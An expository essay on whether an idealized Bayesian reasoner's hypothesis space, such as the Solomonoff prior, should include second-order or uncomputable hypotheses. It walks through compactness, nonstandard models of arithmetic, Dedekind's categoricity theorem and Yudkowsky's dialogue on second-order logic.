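# Should an idealized reasoning agent's hypothesis space go beyond first-order logic?

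## What would it mean for a hypothesis space to go beyond first-order logic?

An idealized reasoner is a mathematical model of an agent that learns from evidence with unlimited time and memory. Researchers in agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealized agents, use such models to work out what good reasoning is before asking how a real person or machine could approximate it. The reasoner starts with a hypothesis space, which is a set of possible descriptions of the world, each with an initial probability. As it receives evidence, it shifts probability among these descriptions. It can never shift probability to a description outside the space, so the choice of space limits what it can come to believe.

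In the best-known model, the descriptions are computer programs. One proposal is to widen the space to include hypotheses stated in second-order logic, which is more expressive than the first-order logic mathematicians usually use to state their axioms. Another is to include hypotheses about things that no computer can compute. People often discuss the two proposals together, and they are easy to confuse. Explaining why they differ requires some definitions from probability, logic and the theory of computation.

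### Priors and updating

An agent's prior is the set of probabilities it assigns before it has any evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* divides the Bayesian rule for updating into two steps, zeroing and rescaling. The agent sets the probability of every possibility that conflicts with the evidence to zero, then multiplies the remaining probabilities by a common factor so that they sum to 1.

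Suppose an agent watches a lamp. It gives probability 0.6 to "the lamp flashes every second", 0.3 to "every two seconds", 0.1 to "every four seconds" and zero to "every three seconds". The lamp does not flash at the first second. The 0.6 drops to zero, and the agent multiplies the other probabilities by 2.5, which gives 0.75, 0.25 and still zero for "every three seconds". If the lamp then flashes for the first time at the third second, every hypothesis with positive probability has failed, and the agent has nothing left to rescale because the true description was never in its space.

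Many hypotheses only make the evidence more or less likely. For these the rule takes the form of Bayes' theorem, where H is the hypothesis and E the evidence:

P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E)

If P(H) is zero, the right-hand side is zero no matter how well H fits the evidence. As the encyclopedia entry notes, surprising evidence can greatly increase a hypothesis's probability "unless it is zero to begin with".

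A prior is therefore a substantive assumption about what the world might be like. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, describes what he calls the establishment view among Bayesians that any such assumption suits some circumstances and fails in others, so no prior is universal. Machine-learning theorists similarly hold that every learning method relies on restrictive assumptions. The Solomonoff prior is the most famous attempt to overcome both limitations.

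### The Solomonoff prior

Ray Solomonoff published the idea in 1964. Encode everything the agent will ever observe as one long string of 0s and 1s. A hypothesis is then a program for some fixed universal computer, meaning a computer that can imitate every other, and the program's output is a candidate for the string. With |p| for the length of program p in bits, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, give the prior probability of data x as

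M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|), summed over all programs p whose output begins with x.

The weight 2^(−|p|) is the chance of producing p by tossing a fair coin for each bit, so a program ten bits longer than another has about a thousandth of its weight. M(x) is the chance that the computer, given coin tosses as input, prints something that begins with x. (To avoid double counting, the sum leaves out programs that only add bits to a shorter program already included.) The agent gives data x a probability of M(xy) / M(x) of continuing with y.

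A toy computer with only three programs shows the arithmetic.

| Program | Length | Output | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 bits | 010101… | 1/4 |
| B | 3 bits | 010000… | 1/8 |
| C | 4 bits | 111111… | 1/16 |

Programs A and B are both consistent with the data 010, so M(010) is 1/4 + 1/8 = 3/8. Only A outputs a 1 next, so the probability that the next bit is 1 is 1/4 divided by 3/8, or 2/3. Data beginning with 00 would have probability zero, so this agent, like the one watching the lamp, would be unable to predict what comes next.

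If program B instead prints 010 and then runs forever without printing anything more, the probability of 0101 is still 1/4, but that of 0100 falls to zero, and 1/8 of the original 3/8 goes to neither continuation. Mathematicians call a function that loses probability in this way a semimeasure. A real universal computer has infinitely many programs, and many of them stall like this. Solomonoff's construction keeps them because no program can list all the computable probability distributions and nothing else, as Kusum (2026) explains in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*. By including semimeasures too, the construction gives every computable hypothesis a positive share, a property called dominance. This covers hypotheses on which the data come from a computable random process.

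Kusum describes the general recipe as a class of data-generating sources, each with a weight that falls as its shortest description gets longer. One can widen such a hypothesis space by adding sources to the class or by changing the language in which the descriptions are written.

### Theories, models and quantifiers

Hypotheses can be written as programs or as sentences, but scientists mostly use sentences. Logicians call a set of sentences a theory, and any structure in which all the sentences are true a model of that theory. "For every number there is a larger one" is true of the whole numbers and of the fractions, so both are models of it. If we add "between any two numbers there is a third", the whole numbers are no longer a model.

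The phrases "for every" (∀) and "there is" (∃) are quantifiers. In first-order logic, they range only over individual objects, such as numbers, points or planets. In second-order logic, they also range over sets, properties or relations of those objects. "Every planet moves" is first-order. "Any two planets have some property in common that no star has" is second-order as worded, because "some property" quantifies over properties.

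Arithmetic supplies the standard example. The principle of induction is that if 0 has a property, and the property always passes from a number to the next one, then every number has it. First-order logic has no variable for "a property". Its substitute is a separate axiom for each formula φ that one can write in the language of arithmetic (∧ means "and", → means "if … then"):

[φ(0) ∧ ∀y (φ(y) → φ(y+1))] → ∀y φ(y)

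There is one such axiom for "y is even or odd", one for "y is smaller than some prime", and so on without end, though a simple program can print the whole list. Second-order logic needs a single axiom, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Second-order and Higher-order Logic* (2019) gives in this form:

∀X ( [X(0) ∧ ∀y (X(y) → X(y+1))] → ∀y X(y) )

The capital X ranges over sets of numbers. To recover any of the first-order axioms, one applies a further principle, comprehension, which guarantees that for every formula there is a set of exactly the objects that satisfy it. But most sets have no formula, so the first-order axioms do not cover them. This is because there are only as many formulas as whole numbers, and Georg Cantor proved that there are more sets of whole numbers than whole numbers. That gap is why first-order arithmetic has nonstandard models, with extra "numbers"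 beyond 0, 1, 2 and so on. The second-order axioms are categorical, or true of only one structure, provided that X ranges over all sets of numbers.

### Two readings of "every set"

Logicians read second-order quantifiers such as ∀X in two ways. Under full semantics, ∀X ranges over every subset of the domain. Under Henkin semantics, which Leon Henkin introduced in 1950, ∀X ranges over a collection of subsets that each model specifies. This collection must satisfy the axioms of second-order logic, including comprehension, so it contains every set that a formula defines, but it may omit others. The two readings agree on a finite domain, because one can define any subset by listing its members. They can differ on an infinite domain. If the domain is the whole numbers, for example, a collection no larger than the domain itself can satisfy all the axioms and still omit most sets of whole numbers.

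Henkin semantics in effect turns second-order logic into first-order logic with several sorts of variable, which keeps the convenient features of first-order logic. The encyclopedia entry on second-order logic explains how to do this by treating sets as another kind of object, with their own variables and a membership relation that ties them to the original objects. Henkin proved that a sentence is provable from the axioms exactly when it is true in all Henkin models, so a program that lists proofs will eventually reach every such sentence. No program can do the same for the sentences that are true in all full models.

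A reasoner can write hypotheses with second-order variables, such as a capital X, without going beyond first-order logic. If only axioms and rules of proof fix the range of those variables, the hypotheses are first-order ones written in second-order notation. Talking about sets isn't enough either, since mathematicians do most of their set theory in a first-order language whose objects are sets. A hypothesis goes beyond first-order logic in the strong sense only under the full reading, where "every set" means every subset of the domain. Philosophers have long disputed whether anyone can mean this, and how.

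### What a computer can decide

A function is computable if some program, given any input, eventually stops with the right answer. The classic uncomputable problem is the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program will ever stop on a given input. No program D can solve it, because one could write a second program that runs D on the second program's own code, then loops forever if D answers "stops" and stops if D answers "runs forever". D would be wrong about that program. A halting oracle is an imagined device that correctly answers whether any program will stop on any input.

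Uncomputability comes in degrees. A function is limit-computable if some program produces a series of guesses that settles on the right value, even with no signal that it has settled. The halting problem is limit-computable. A procedure can start with the guess "runs for ever", run the program in question, and change the guess if the program stops. The guess changes at most once and ends up correct, but someone who sees "runs for ever" after a million steps cannot know whether it will change later. Leike and Hutter compare such a procedure to an algorithm that one can interrupt at any time for a preliminary answer.

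The arithmetical hierarchy extends this by sorting sets of numbers into levels, according to how many alternating quantifiers are needed in front of a computable condition to define them. "There is a step at which this program stops" takes one quantifier. "For every input there is a step at which this program stops" takes two, and a halting oracle is not enough to decide it. Emil Post proved that each further quantifier corresponds to an oracle for the level below, a theorem that Leike and Hutter use throughout. Limit-computable functions are the highest level that an ordinary machine can approach through successive guesses.

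### A richer language, or uncomputable things

A hypothesis space can go beyond first-order logic in two ways. An expressive extension lets the agent state its hypotheses in a richer language. A computational extension adds hypotheses about things that no program can compute, whatever language describes them.

The clearest proof that these differ is that first-order logic already reaches the halting problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions* sets out the construction, which goes back to Stephen Kleene in 1936. Number all programs, and encode the complete record of a computation, step by step, as one large number s. Let T(e, n, s) hold when s encodes a finished run of program e on input n. Checking T is routine, because s already contains every step, and Kurt Gödel's coding techniques make it possible to write T using only addition, multiplication and first-order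 logic. Then

program e stops on input n ⟺ ∃s T(e, n, s)

The variable s ranges over numbers, so the formula is first-order. Over the standard natural numbers, it defines a set that no program can decide. Formulas with more quantifiers over numbers define the sets at every higher level of the arithmetical hierarchy. An agent could add a halting oracle to its hypothesis space, then an oracle for machines that have halting oracles, and so on for any finite number of levels, and each added hypothesis would still be expressible in first-order arithmetic.

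The formula makes it easy to write down a hypothesis about data: "the nth bit you observe is 1 exactly when program number n stops on input n". This hypothesis picks out one infinite string. Every finite stretch of the string has positive Solomonoff probability, since some program prints that stretch and then continues differently. But no program prints the whole string, and the probability of longer and longer stretches shrinks towards zero. A short first-order sentence, taken as a complete description of the world, can therefore fall outside the usual hypothesis space, and the Solomonoff prior covers much less than first-order logic can express.

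The argument's condition that the formula be "read in the ordinary numbers" deserves suspicion. In a nonstandard model of arithmetic, the s that satisfies T may be one of the extra "numbers", which encodes no real computation, so the formula can be true of a program that never stops. The first-order formula defines the halting set only for someone who has already fixed which numbers are meant. A supporter of second-order logic will reply that the single induction axiom fixes them. The two extensions are distinct, but an argument for the computational one may rely partly on the expressive one.

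Conversely, second-order sentences often describe computable things. For example, a second-order sentence can define a connected network by quantifying over sets of points: a network is connected if every non-empty set of its points that contains all the neighbours of its members contains every point. No first-order sentence about points and links can define connectedness, even for finite networks, but a simple program can test whether a finite network is connected. A program can also decide the truth of every sentence in a language that describes the whole numbers with only the operation "add one" and allows quantifiers over all sets of numbers, on the full reading, but not over relations. The encyclopedia entry on second-order logic credits this theorem to work by Büchi and others in the 1960s.

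The discussion under *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction*, a 2012 post by the computer scientist Wei Dai, includes an expressive extension of the Solomonoff prior. It uses a chosen second-order theory, written in an alphabet of n symbols. Each description of an object adds n^(−l) to that object's probability if it is l symbols long. With an alphabet of two symbols the weight is 2^(−l), as before, but a string can now describe an object without saying how to compute it. One commenter tested the idea with the string "0 if the continuum hypothesis is true, otherwise 1". The continuum hypothesis states that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers and smaller than the set of real numbers, and the standard axioms of set theory neither prove nor refute it. Dai answered that the string should count towards 0 if the hypothesis is true and towards 1 if it is false. A trivial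 program can print either digit, so the only difficulty is in determining which one the string describes.

Kusum uses a computational extension that earlier researchers built. Its hypotheses are still machines, but they have access to an oracle that answers questions about the behaviour of other machines with the same access. This class extends beyond what ordinary programs can generate, and stating its hypotheses doesn't require a second-order language.

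### What the agent computes, what it states and what the world contains

Much confusion on this subject comes from conflating what an agent can compute, what hypotheses it can state, and what exists in the world outside it. An agent can state hypotheses that it has no general method of deciding. For example, a mathematician who cannot solve the halting problem can still write ∃s T(e, n, s), the formula for "program e halts on input n", prove theorems about it, and check other people's proofs. All of this is computable work on finite strings of symbols.

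Nature may also be uncomputable. Sterkenburg quotes the statistician Schervish, who wrote that nature is not, to his knowledge, "hampered by the same computability restrictions as statisticians are", and uses the remark to separate two defences of a prior over computable hypotheses. The first is that the prior is good because the data come from a computable source. This commits its defender to something like a physical Church–Turing thesis, the claim that nature is computable, which Sterkenburg finds hard to evaluate. The second is that an agent who predicts nearly as well as every rival method has little to regret, even if the data are uncomputable and everybody predicts them badly. This defence requires only the assumption that every rival method is a program, not any claim about nature.

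That second defence is awkward because the Solomonoff prior is not itself a program. Leike and Hutter show that its predictions are limit-computable, but not computable in any stronger sense. The idealized agent in the standard model thus performs a calculation that none of its own hypotheses can, so an argument about what such an agent should believe does not automatically apply to a machine that someone could build.

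In May 2009, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI alignment, distinguished the agent from the world in a reply to Dai's *Berry's Paradox and universal distribution* (2009). He wrote that Solomonoff's prior is meant to do as well as any computable way of assigning probabilities to the universe, and does not assume that the universe is computable. If someone's reasoning about uncomputable systems is itself computable, he argued, that reasoning is already among the programs the prior sums over. If he is right, advocates of a wider space must show both that the world might contain a halting oracle and that an agent with the hypothesis "this is a halting oracle" would do something that no program in the old space does.

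## What can second-order axioms say that first-order axioms cannot?

The argument for going beyond first-order logic starts with arithmetic. First-order axioms for arithmetic always have nonstandard models, while second-order axioms, under full semantics, rule them out. Both facts have short proofs.

### Why first-order arithmetic has extra numbers

First-order Peano arithmetic has a few axioms about zero, successor (the next number), addition and multiplication, plus an induction axiom for each formula. The proof that it has nonstandard models uses the compactness theorem, which states that a first-order theory has a model if every finite part of it does.

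Compactness follows from the completeness theorem, which Gödel proved in 1929. The theorem states that every sentence true in all models of a first-order theory can be proved from the theory's axioms. Suppose a theory has no model. Then a contradiction is true in all its models, because there is none in which it fails, so the axioms prove a contradiction. That proof is finite, so it uses only finitely many of the axioms. Those axioms together imply a contradiction, so they have no model either.

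The argument about arithmetic then takes four steps.

1. Add a new name, c, to the language, along with the axioms c ≠ 0, c ≠ 1, c ≠ 2 and so on without end.
2. Take any finite part of this larger theory. It contains only finitely many of the new axioms, such as c ≠ 0, c ≠ 5 and c ≠ 17. The ordinary numbers satisfy all of it if c names 18.
3. Every finite part therefore has a model, so by compactness the whole theory has one.
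4. In that model, c is different from 0, 1, 2 and every other ordinary number. The model still satisfies all the original axioms, so it is a model of Peano arithmetic with at least one extra "number".

Stronger first-order axioms do not help, because step 2 works even if we start with every first-order sentence that is true of the natural numbers. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare point out that the argument also applies to a larger language that covers real numbers and sets.

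In *Standard and Nonstandard Numbers* (2012), Yudkowsky works out what such a model looks like. The extra number c is larger than every ordinary number. It has a successor c + 1, a predecessor c − 1, and so on, forming a chain that is infinite in both directions, like the positive and negative whole numbers. The number c + c is larger than everything in that chain, so it belongs to a higher one. Every number is even or odd, so either c or c + 1 can be halved, and the result belongs to a lower chain. Similar reasoning puts another chain between any two. The smallest nonstandard models therefore consist of the ordinary numbers followed by infinitely many chains, which are ordered like the fractions.

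First-order induction excludes some unwanted structures. The basic axioms about successor allow three extra objects in a loop, each the successor of the one before. But the formula x ≠ x + 3 is true of 0, and if it is true of one number, it is true of the next. The induction axiom for that formula therefore makes it true of every number, which excludes the loop. Induction cannot exclude the chains in this way, because no formula in a nonstandard model is true of the ordinary numbers and false of the extra ones. Such a formula would be true of 0, and if it were true of one number, it would be true of the next, so induction would make it true of the extra numbers as well.

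Nonstandard models limit what first-order Peano arithmetic can prove about programs. If a program stops at step 97, Peano arithmetic proves that it stops, because every model contains 97. If a program never stops, there may still be a nonstandard model in which it stops at a step whose number is nonstandard, and then the axioms cannot prove that it runs forever.

### Dedekind's theorem

In 1888, Richard Dedekind showed that the natural numbers have a categorical description. In modern terms, three second-order axioms are enough:

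- 0 is not the successor of any number.
- Different numbers have different successors.
- Any set that contains 0, and contains the successor of each of its members, contains every number.

The third axiom excludes the chains. If a model contained an extra number c, the set of ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on would still contain 0 and the successor of each of its members. By the axiom, that set would then contain every number in the model, including c, which contradicts the assumption that c is not an ordinary number. Under full semantics, the axiom applies to this set whether or not a formula defines it.

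Dedekind's theorem goes further and states that any two models of the axioms have the same structure. *Second order logic and Set Theory Redux* (Väänänen, 2026) outlines a proof. Let N and N′ be two models, with zeros 0 and 0′. Call a relation between N and N′ closed if it pairs 0 with 0′ and, whenever it pairs x with y, also pairs the successor of x with the successor of y. Let F be the set of pairs that belong to every closed relation. F is the smallest closed relation, so removing any pair from it leaves a relation that is not closed. Let X be the set of members of N that F pairs with exactly one member of N′.

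1. X contains 0. F pairs 0 with 0′. If F also paired 0 with something else, one could remove that second pair and still have a closed relation, because 0 is not a successor and so no other pair requires it. That is impossible, since F is the smallest closed relation.
2. If X contains x, it also contains the successor of x. F pairs x with a single y, so it pairs the successor of x with the successor of y. One could remove any other pair involving the successor of x, because only a second partner for x could require it, and x has no second partner.
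3. By the induction axiom, X contains every member of N.

The same argument with N and N′ exchanged shows that F pairs each member of N′ with exactly one member of N. F is therefore a perfect matching that preserves zero and successor, so the two models have the same structure.

Step 3 is the line that depends on "all subsets". The definition of X refers to N′, which lies outside N, so there may be no formula about N alone that defines X. Under full semantics, the induction axiom covers X simply because X is a subset of N. Under Henkin semantics, the collection of sets that comes with N may omit X, and the proof stops there. Button and Walsh (2015), in *Structure and Categoricity*, observe that the theorem is relevant only to someone who has already ruled out Henkin semantics. (A weaker result, internal categoricity, survives when both structures lie inside one Henkin model.)

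The three axioms do not mention addition or multiplication. First-order arithmetic needs separate axioms for these, but second-order logic can define them. In *Logical Pinpointing* (2012), Yudkowsky shows how to replace a statement about sums with one that begins "for every relation that works exactly like addition".

All full models of the axioms have the same structure, so any sentence of arithmetic is either true in all of them or false in all of them. Every question about the natural numbers therefore has an answer that follows from the axioms, but the axioms do not provide a method for finding it.

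### Finiteness, connectedness and the size of the real line

Second-order logic can also express that there are only finitely many things. The following sentence, in which F ranges over functions, is true exactly when the domain is infinite:

∃F [ ∀x ∀y (F(x) = F(y) → x = y) ∧ ∃z ∀x F(x) ≠ z ]

A second-order sentence can state that some function assigns a different object to each object and still leaves one out. Adding one is such a function on the natural numbers, since it never yields 0. Every infinite domain has such a function and no finite domain does, so the negation of the sentence means "there are finitely many things". No first-order sentence has that meaning. If one did, we could add to it the axioms "there are at least two things", "there are at least three things" and so on. Every finite part of the resulting theory would have a model, so by compactness the whole theory would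 have one, which would have to be both finite and infinite.

Compactness also shows why no first-order sentence can define connected networks. Suppose one did. Name two points a and b, and add the axioms "no path of one link joins a and b", "no path of two links joins a and b" and so on. A long enough line of points with a and b at its ends satisfies any finite number of these axioms. By compactness, some connected network would then satisfy all of them, so no path of any length would join a and b, which contradicts the network being connected.

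The real numbers can be axiomatized by adding one second-order axiom to the usual rules for arithmetic and order: every non-empty set of numbers that has an upper bound has a least upper bound. The fractions don't satisfy this axiom, because those whose square is less than 2 have no least upper bound among the fractions. Under full semantics these axioms are categorical, so they fix the size of the real line along with the rest of its structure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy constructs a second-order sentence that has a model exactly when the continuum hypothesis is true.

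First-order axioms have no such control over size. The Löwenheim–Skolem theorem states that if a first-order theory in a countable language has an infinite model, it has a model of every infinite size. We can get a larger model by adding as many new names as we want, with axioms stating that they all name different things, and applying compactness. To get a countable model, we start with a countable set of objects from a larger model. Whenever the larger model has an object that satisfies a formula about objects already in the set, we add one such object, and we repeat this for countably many rounds. The set stays countable because a countable language has only countably many formulas, and it satisfies the same first-order sentences as the original model.

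For example, the set of real numbers that solve polynomial equations with whole-number coefficients is countable, and it includes √2 but not π. Yet every first-order sentence about addition, multiplication and order that is true of the real line is also true of this set.

As Hyttinen, Kangas and Väänänen (2012) write in *On Second-order Characterizability*, a single first-order sentence can characterize only finite structures, while a single second-order sentence can characterize almost any familiar mathematical structure. Most structures still cannot be characterized by a sentence of either logic, because there are more sets of natural numbers than there are sentences, and marking the numbers in each set gives a different structure.

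### No program can list the consequences

The first drawback of this precision is the loss of compactness. If we add a constant c and the axioms c ≠ 0, c ≠ 1, c ≠ 2 and so on to Dedekind's axioms, every finite part of the resulting theory has a model. The whole theory has none, because Dedekind's axioms allow no elements other than 0, 1, 2 and so on.

The second drawback is that full second-order logic has no complete proof system. No program can list every sentence that follows from the axioms under full semantics, because such a list would let a program solve the halting problem, which is impossible. The axioms settle every question about numbers, so for any program e and input n, either "e stops on n" or "e never stops on n" follows from them. A program could decide whether e stops on n by searching the list until one of the two sentences appeared. This argument applies to every set of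 proof rules that a computer can check, so better rules would not help.

Gödel pointed this out in 1930. Väänänen quotes a passage from Gödel's doctoral thesis that contains an early form of the idea: if some problem about the real numbers were unsolvable, the axioms would have two models with different structures, yet all their models can be proved to have the same structure. Gödel left the passage out of the published version. *Undecidability, Incompleteness, and Completeness of Second-Order Logic in Coq* (Koch and Kirst, 2022) gives a computer-checked proof that derives incompleteness from the categoricity of second-order arithmetic.

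Under full semantics, deciding whether a second-order sentence is valid (true in every structure) is also much harder than the halting problem. A halting oracle could decide whether a first-order sentence is valid by determining whether a search for a proof would ever stop. But second-order validity lies above every level of the arithmetical hierarchy.

Väänänen (2012), in *Second order logic or set theory?*, gives the exact complexity of second-order validity, which is Π2-complete in set theory. A Π2 statement has the form "for every set x there is a set y such that …", where any further quantifiers range only over members of sets already given. The first two quantifiers range over the whole universe of sets, not just over numbers. "Complete" means that validity is itself a Π2 property and that a program can turn any other Π2 question about a number into the question of whether some second-order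 sentence is valid.

The proof uses statements of the opposite form, "there is a set x such that for every set y …". Väänänen constructs second-order sentences whose only models are certain large initial stretches of the universe of sets. A statement of this form is true of the whole universe exactly when it is true in one of these stretches, and so exactly when a corresponding second-order sentence has a model. Therefore, even an oracle for every second-order truth about the real numbers could not decide validity. The same holds for any other single structure that a second-order sentence characterizes.

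### What the usual rules can prove

Mathematicians can still prove theorems in second-order logic. The usual rules extend those of first-order logic with comprehension, and often with axioms of choice. Väänänen (2025), in *Model theory of second order logic*, gives a simple version of the translation into first-order logic, with just two sorts: objects and sets of objects. The formula X(y) becomes y E X, where E is the membership relation, and the induction axiom becomes

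∀X ( [0 E X ∧ ∀y (y E X → (y+1) E X)] → ∀y y E X )

Here X is an ordinary variable for objects of the second sort, so the axiom is first-order. Comprehension becomes a list of first-order axioms, one for each formula. A second-order sentence has a proof under the usual rules exactly when its translation has a proof in the two-sorted theory.

The two-sorted theory therefore has the same limits as other first-order theories. If we add a name c and the axioms c ≠ 0, c ≠ 1 and so on, compactness gives a model with extra numbers. The induction axiom is still true in this model because the second sort does not include the set of ordinary numbers. Koch and Kirst use this kind of translation to extend compactness and the Löwenheim–Skolem theorem to second-order logic with Henkin semantics.

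The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows why we cannot rule out such models by adding an axiom that no sets are missing. The natural candidate is "for every set X there is a set Y with the same members". But X and Y both range only over the sets in the model, so the sentence is true in every model, including those that omit most sets.

Second-order axioms can still lead to new theorems. For instance, second-order arithmetic proves that first-order Peano arithmetic is consistent, which Peano arithmetic cannot prove about itself. Väänänen therefore objects to the common claim that Henkin semantics takes us back to first-order logic, and compares the resulting theories to Peano arithmetic and set theory. But Peano arithmetic and set theory are also first-order theories, and standard set theory proves everything about numbers that second-order arithmetic does, and more. The extra theorems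 come from stronger assumptions about which sets exist, and a first-order reasoner can make the same assumptions.

The logician Georg Kreisel argued in 1967 that second-order set theory settles the continuum hypothesis, since either the hypothesis or its negation follows from the axioms under full semantics. But according to *Categorical large cardinals and the tension between categoricity and set-theoretic reflection* (2020), we have no sound, complete and checkable proof system for finding out which. Väänänen makes a similar point about skipping formal proof and reasoning directly from what the axioms mean. Categorical axioms describe only one structure, so checking whether a sentence holds in all their models means checking whether it is true in that structure, which was the original question.

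Second-order logic is therefore more powerful because of the structures an interpreter takes its sentences to describe, not because of what a program can prove from them.

### Whether to stop at second order

Third-order logic also quantifies over sets of sets, but Yudkowsky has suggested that it cannot characterize more structures than second-order logic can. As far as he knew, no logic can, because any third-order axioms that characterize a structure have second-order counterparts that characterize the same one.

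Jaakko Hintikka proved the theorem behind this remark in 1955, and Richard Montague developed it further in 1963. The construction starts with a domain U and adds one new object for each subset of U, with a relation E that links each new object to the members of its subset. A second-order axiom can guarantee that no subset is missing. A set of subsets of U is now a set of new objects, so a third-order quantifier over U becomes a second-order quantifier over the larger domain. Repeating the construction reduces fourth-order logic and higher finite orders to second-order logic. A program can carry out the translation, so deciding validity is equally hard for every finite order from the second upwards.

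However, the translation describes a larger structure that contains the original one, so the remark fails if the axioms have to describe the original structure alone. One counterexample is the natural numbers with a mark on each number that encodes a true second-order sentence about the natural numbers. A third-order sentence can characterize this structure, because third-order logic can define truth for second-order logic. If a second-order sentence also characterized it, only one way of marking the numbers would satisfy that sentence, and a second-order formula could define second-order truth by referring to that marking. Alfred Tarski's theorem on the undefinability of truth rules this out.

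Väänänen explains why the extra objects are hard to remove. If a sentence characterizes a structure that has a relation R, one can drop R from the structure and begin the sentence with "there is a relation R such that …". Second-order logic has no comparable way to say "there are further objects outside this domain such that …". His example is the first measurable cardinal, an infinite size so large that the standard axioms of set theory cannot prove it exists. If it exists, no second-order sentence characterizes its ordering alone, but a second-order sentence can characterize that ordering together with enough of the surrounding sets.

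Some structures cannot be characterized by a second-order sentence, even as a definable part of a larger structure. One example is the natural numbers with a mark on each number that encodes a valid second-order sentence. The language of set theory can define this marking, but Väänänen proves that second-order validity is too complex to reduce to the second-order truths of any structure that a second-order sentence characterizes, however large. No such structure can therefore contain the marked numbers as a definable part. Second-order logic forms the collection of all subsets of a domain once, whereas set theory repeats the operation without end. Anyone who adopts second-order logic because first-order axioms fail to single out the intended structures has a similar reason to adopt set theory. Its formulas are first-order, and its ability to define more than second-order logic depends on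 reading "every set" as every set there is.

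## Does describing the physical world require second-order concepts?

Full semantics doesn't help a reasoner prove theorems, because the rules of proof are the same without it, but it might help a reasoner predict what it will observe if time or space has a structure that first-order axioms cannot pin down. Yudkowsky's *Second-Order Logic* (2013) makes this case in a dialogue between a defender of second-order logic, who asks how the choice of logic would affect what an artificial intelligence does in the physical universe, and a speaker who represents mathematicians who distrust it.

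### Apples, clouds and seconds

The dialogue builds on an account of applied mathematics from Yudkowsky's *Logical Pinpointing*, published two months earlier. Axioms single out a structure, such as the natural numbers, and theorems about that structure hold for any physical thing that obeys the axioms. Apples in a bowl obey them as long as no apple appears or vanishes, so two apples and two more make four unless, for example, somebody steals one. Clouds do not obey the axioms, because two clouds can merge into one. Only observation can show which things behave like numbers.

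Time seems to behave like the natural numbers too. Every second has a next second, and no second repeats. Most people would add that any future second is finitely many seconds away, but first-order axioms cannot express this. If time had to satisfy only the first-order Peano axioms, it could include moments later than every second that is finitely far away, in endless chains like those in nonstandard models.

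People often exclude such moments without noticing that they have used second-order logic. In *Standard and Nonstandard Numbers*, one speaker tries to rule out loops by saying that there is no group of numbers in which every member is the successor of another member. This works, and it also rules out chains with no beginning, but it quantifies over groups. The defender in the 2013 dialogue thinks that physical time has no extra moments and that an AI should be able to think so. (The philosopher Hartry Field has argued in the other direction, using assumptions about physical time to give "finite" a definite meaning.)

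### A machine that searches for a contradiction

The defender's test case is a machine that goes through every possible proof from first-order Peano arithmetic and stops if it finds a contradiction, such as a proof that 0 = 1. Almost everyone expects it to run forever. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, however, its axioms do not imply this:

1. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so it cannot prove that the machine never stops.
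2. Adding "the machine stops" as a new axiom therefore leads to no contradiction. By the completeness theorem, the enlarged theory has a model.
3. For any ordinary number n, Peano arithmetic can prove that the machine is still running at step n, by tracing the first n steps. In the model from step 2, the machine must therefore stop at a step later than every ordinary number.

An agent that believed only that time is some model of Peano arithmetic would have to allow for this model. The second-order axioms exclude it under full semantics. The defender concludes that only second-order logic gives us reason to expect the machine to keep running, and points out that this expectation is falsifiable, since it would be proved wrong if the machine stopped.

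Some readers of the dialogue wondered whether "this machine never stops" is a prediction, since nobody can finish watching. One commenter answered that it summarizes infinitely many testable predictions: the machine has not stopped after one step, after two steps, and so on. That answer is reasonable, but it weakens the defender's case, because Peano arithmetic already proves each of those predictions (step 3 above). The first-order and second-order reasoners therefore expect the same result from every check anyone could make at an ordinary time.

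The first-order reasoner lacks only the general statement that covers all the checks. That statement is useful because proving the result for step n directly means tracing n steps of the run, which has little advantage over watching the machine run.

### Set theory gives the same prediction

The sceptic replies that Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory (ZF), a different first-order theory whose objects are sets, supplies the general statement. ZF proves that some set satisfies all the axioms of Peano arithmetic. It can also represent formulas and proofs as sets, and prove that whatever first-order logic derives from sentences true of a structure is also true of it. Since "0 = 1" is false of the set that satisfies Peano's axioms, no proof from those axioms can end with it. An agent that identifies moments of time with the natural numbers of ZF will therefore expect the machine to run forever. Some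 models of ZF have extra numbers, but the machine does not stop at any of them.

The defender answers by making the machine search for a contradiction in ZF. If ZF is consistent, it cannot prove that it is, and the same three steps give a model of ZF in which the new machine stops at a nonstandard time. A stronger set theory, with an axiom that provides a set large enough to be a model of ZF, proves that the new machine never stops. But the same argument applies to a machine that searches for a contradiction in the stronger theory, and likewise for every consistent theory of this kind whose axioms a program can list.

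The defender finds it suspicious that people who come to trust a stronger theory always expect time to have fewer of these extra moments. There is no obvious reason for physical time to match the strongest theory anyone has written down. The defender thinks people are "secretly assuming that only standard times exist", whichever theory they use to derive a prediction.

This seems right as a description of how people reason, but it is less clear that second-order logic helps. Under the usual rules of proof, second-order arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency either, so one can build a machine for it as well. Under full semantics, its axioms do imply that this machine never stops, but the usual rules cannot prove this from the axioms. Each time an agent trusts a theory and expects the theory's machine to run forever, it adds an assumption that is a first-order sentence of arithmetic. A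 first-order reasoner can also ask what probability to assign to such mathematical sentences.

### How set theory feels from the inside

The defender, asked what believing in second-order logic would amount to, guesses that the AI should act as if only the "actually smallest" numbers ever appear in physics. "Smallest" is relative to a true mathematical universe that the AI believes it lives in but knows it cannot fully describe. The sceptic asks what behaviour would distinguish this from believing it lives in some model of first-order set theory.

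The question has force because ZFC (ZF with the axiom of choice) proves that every consistent first-order theory has a model that is a set. Suppose some mathematicians live inside a model of ZFC that has nonstandard numbers. Every model they can study is a set in their universe. They never find a model of arithmetic with fewer numbers than their own, or a model whose collection of all subsets of some set is larger than theirs. They can check every line of Dedekind's proof that the second-order axioms have only one model, and conclude that the axioms describe their numbers, which include the nonstandard ones. They would be as confident as we are that they had excluded all nonstandard numbers.

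The sceptic sums this up by saying that second-order logic is "how first-order set theory feels from the inside". The defender answers "Maybe", but argues that even if neither humans nor a superintelligence can properly talk about "all finite times and only those", it does not follow that reality is limited in the same way. This point may well be true, but it no longer supports giving an agent second-order hypotheses, because the defender has conceded that the agent may be unable to state them with the intended meaning.

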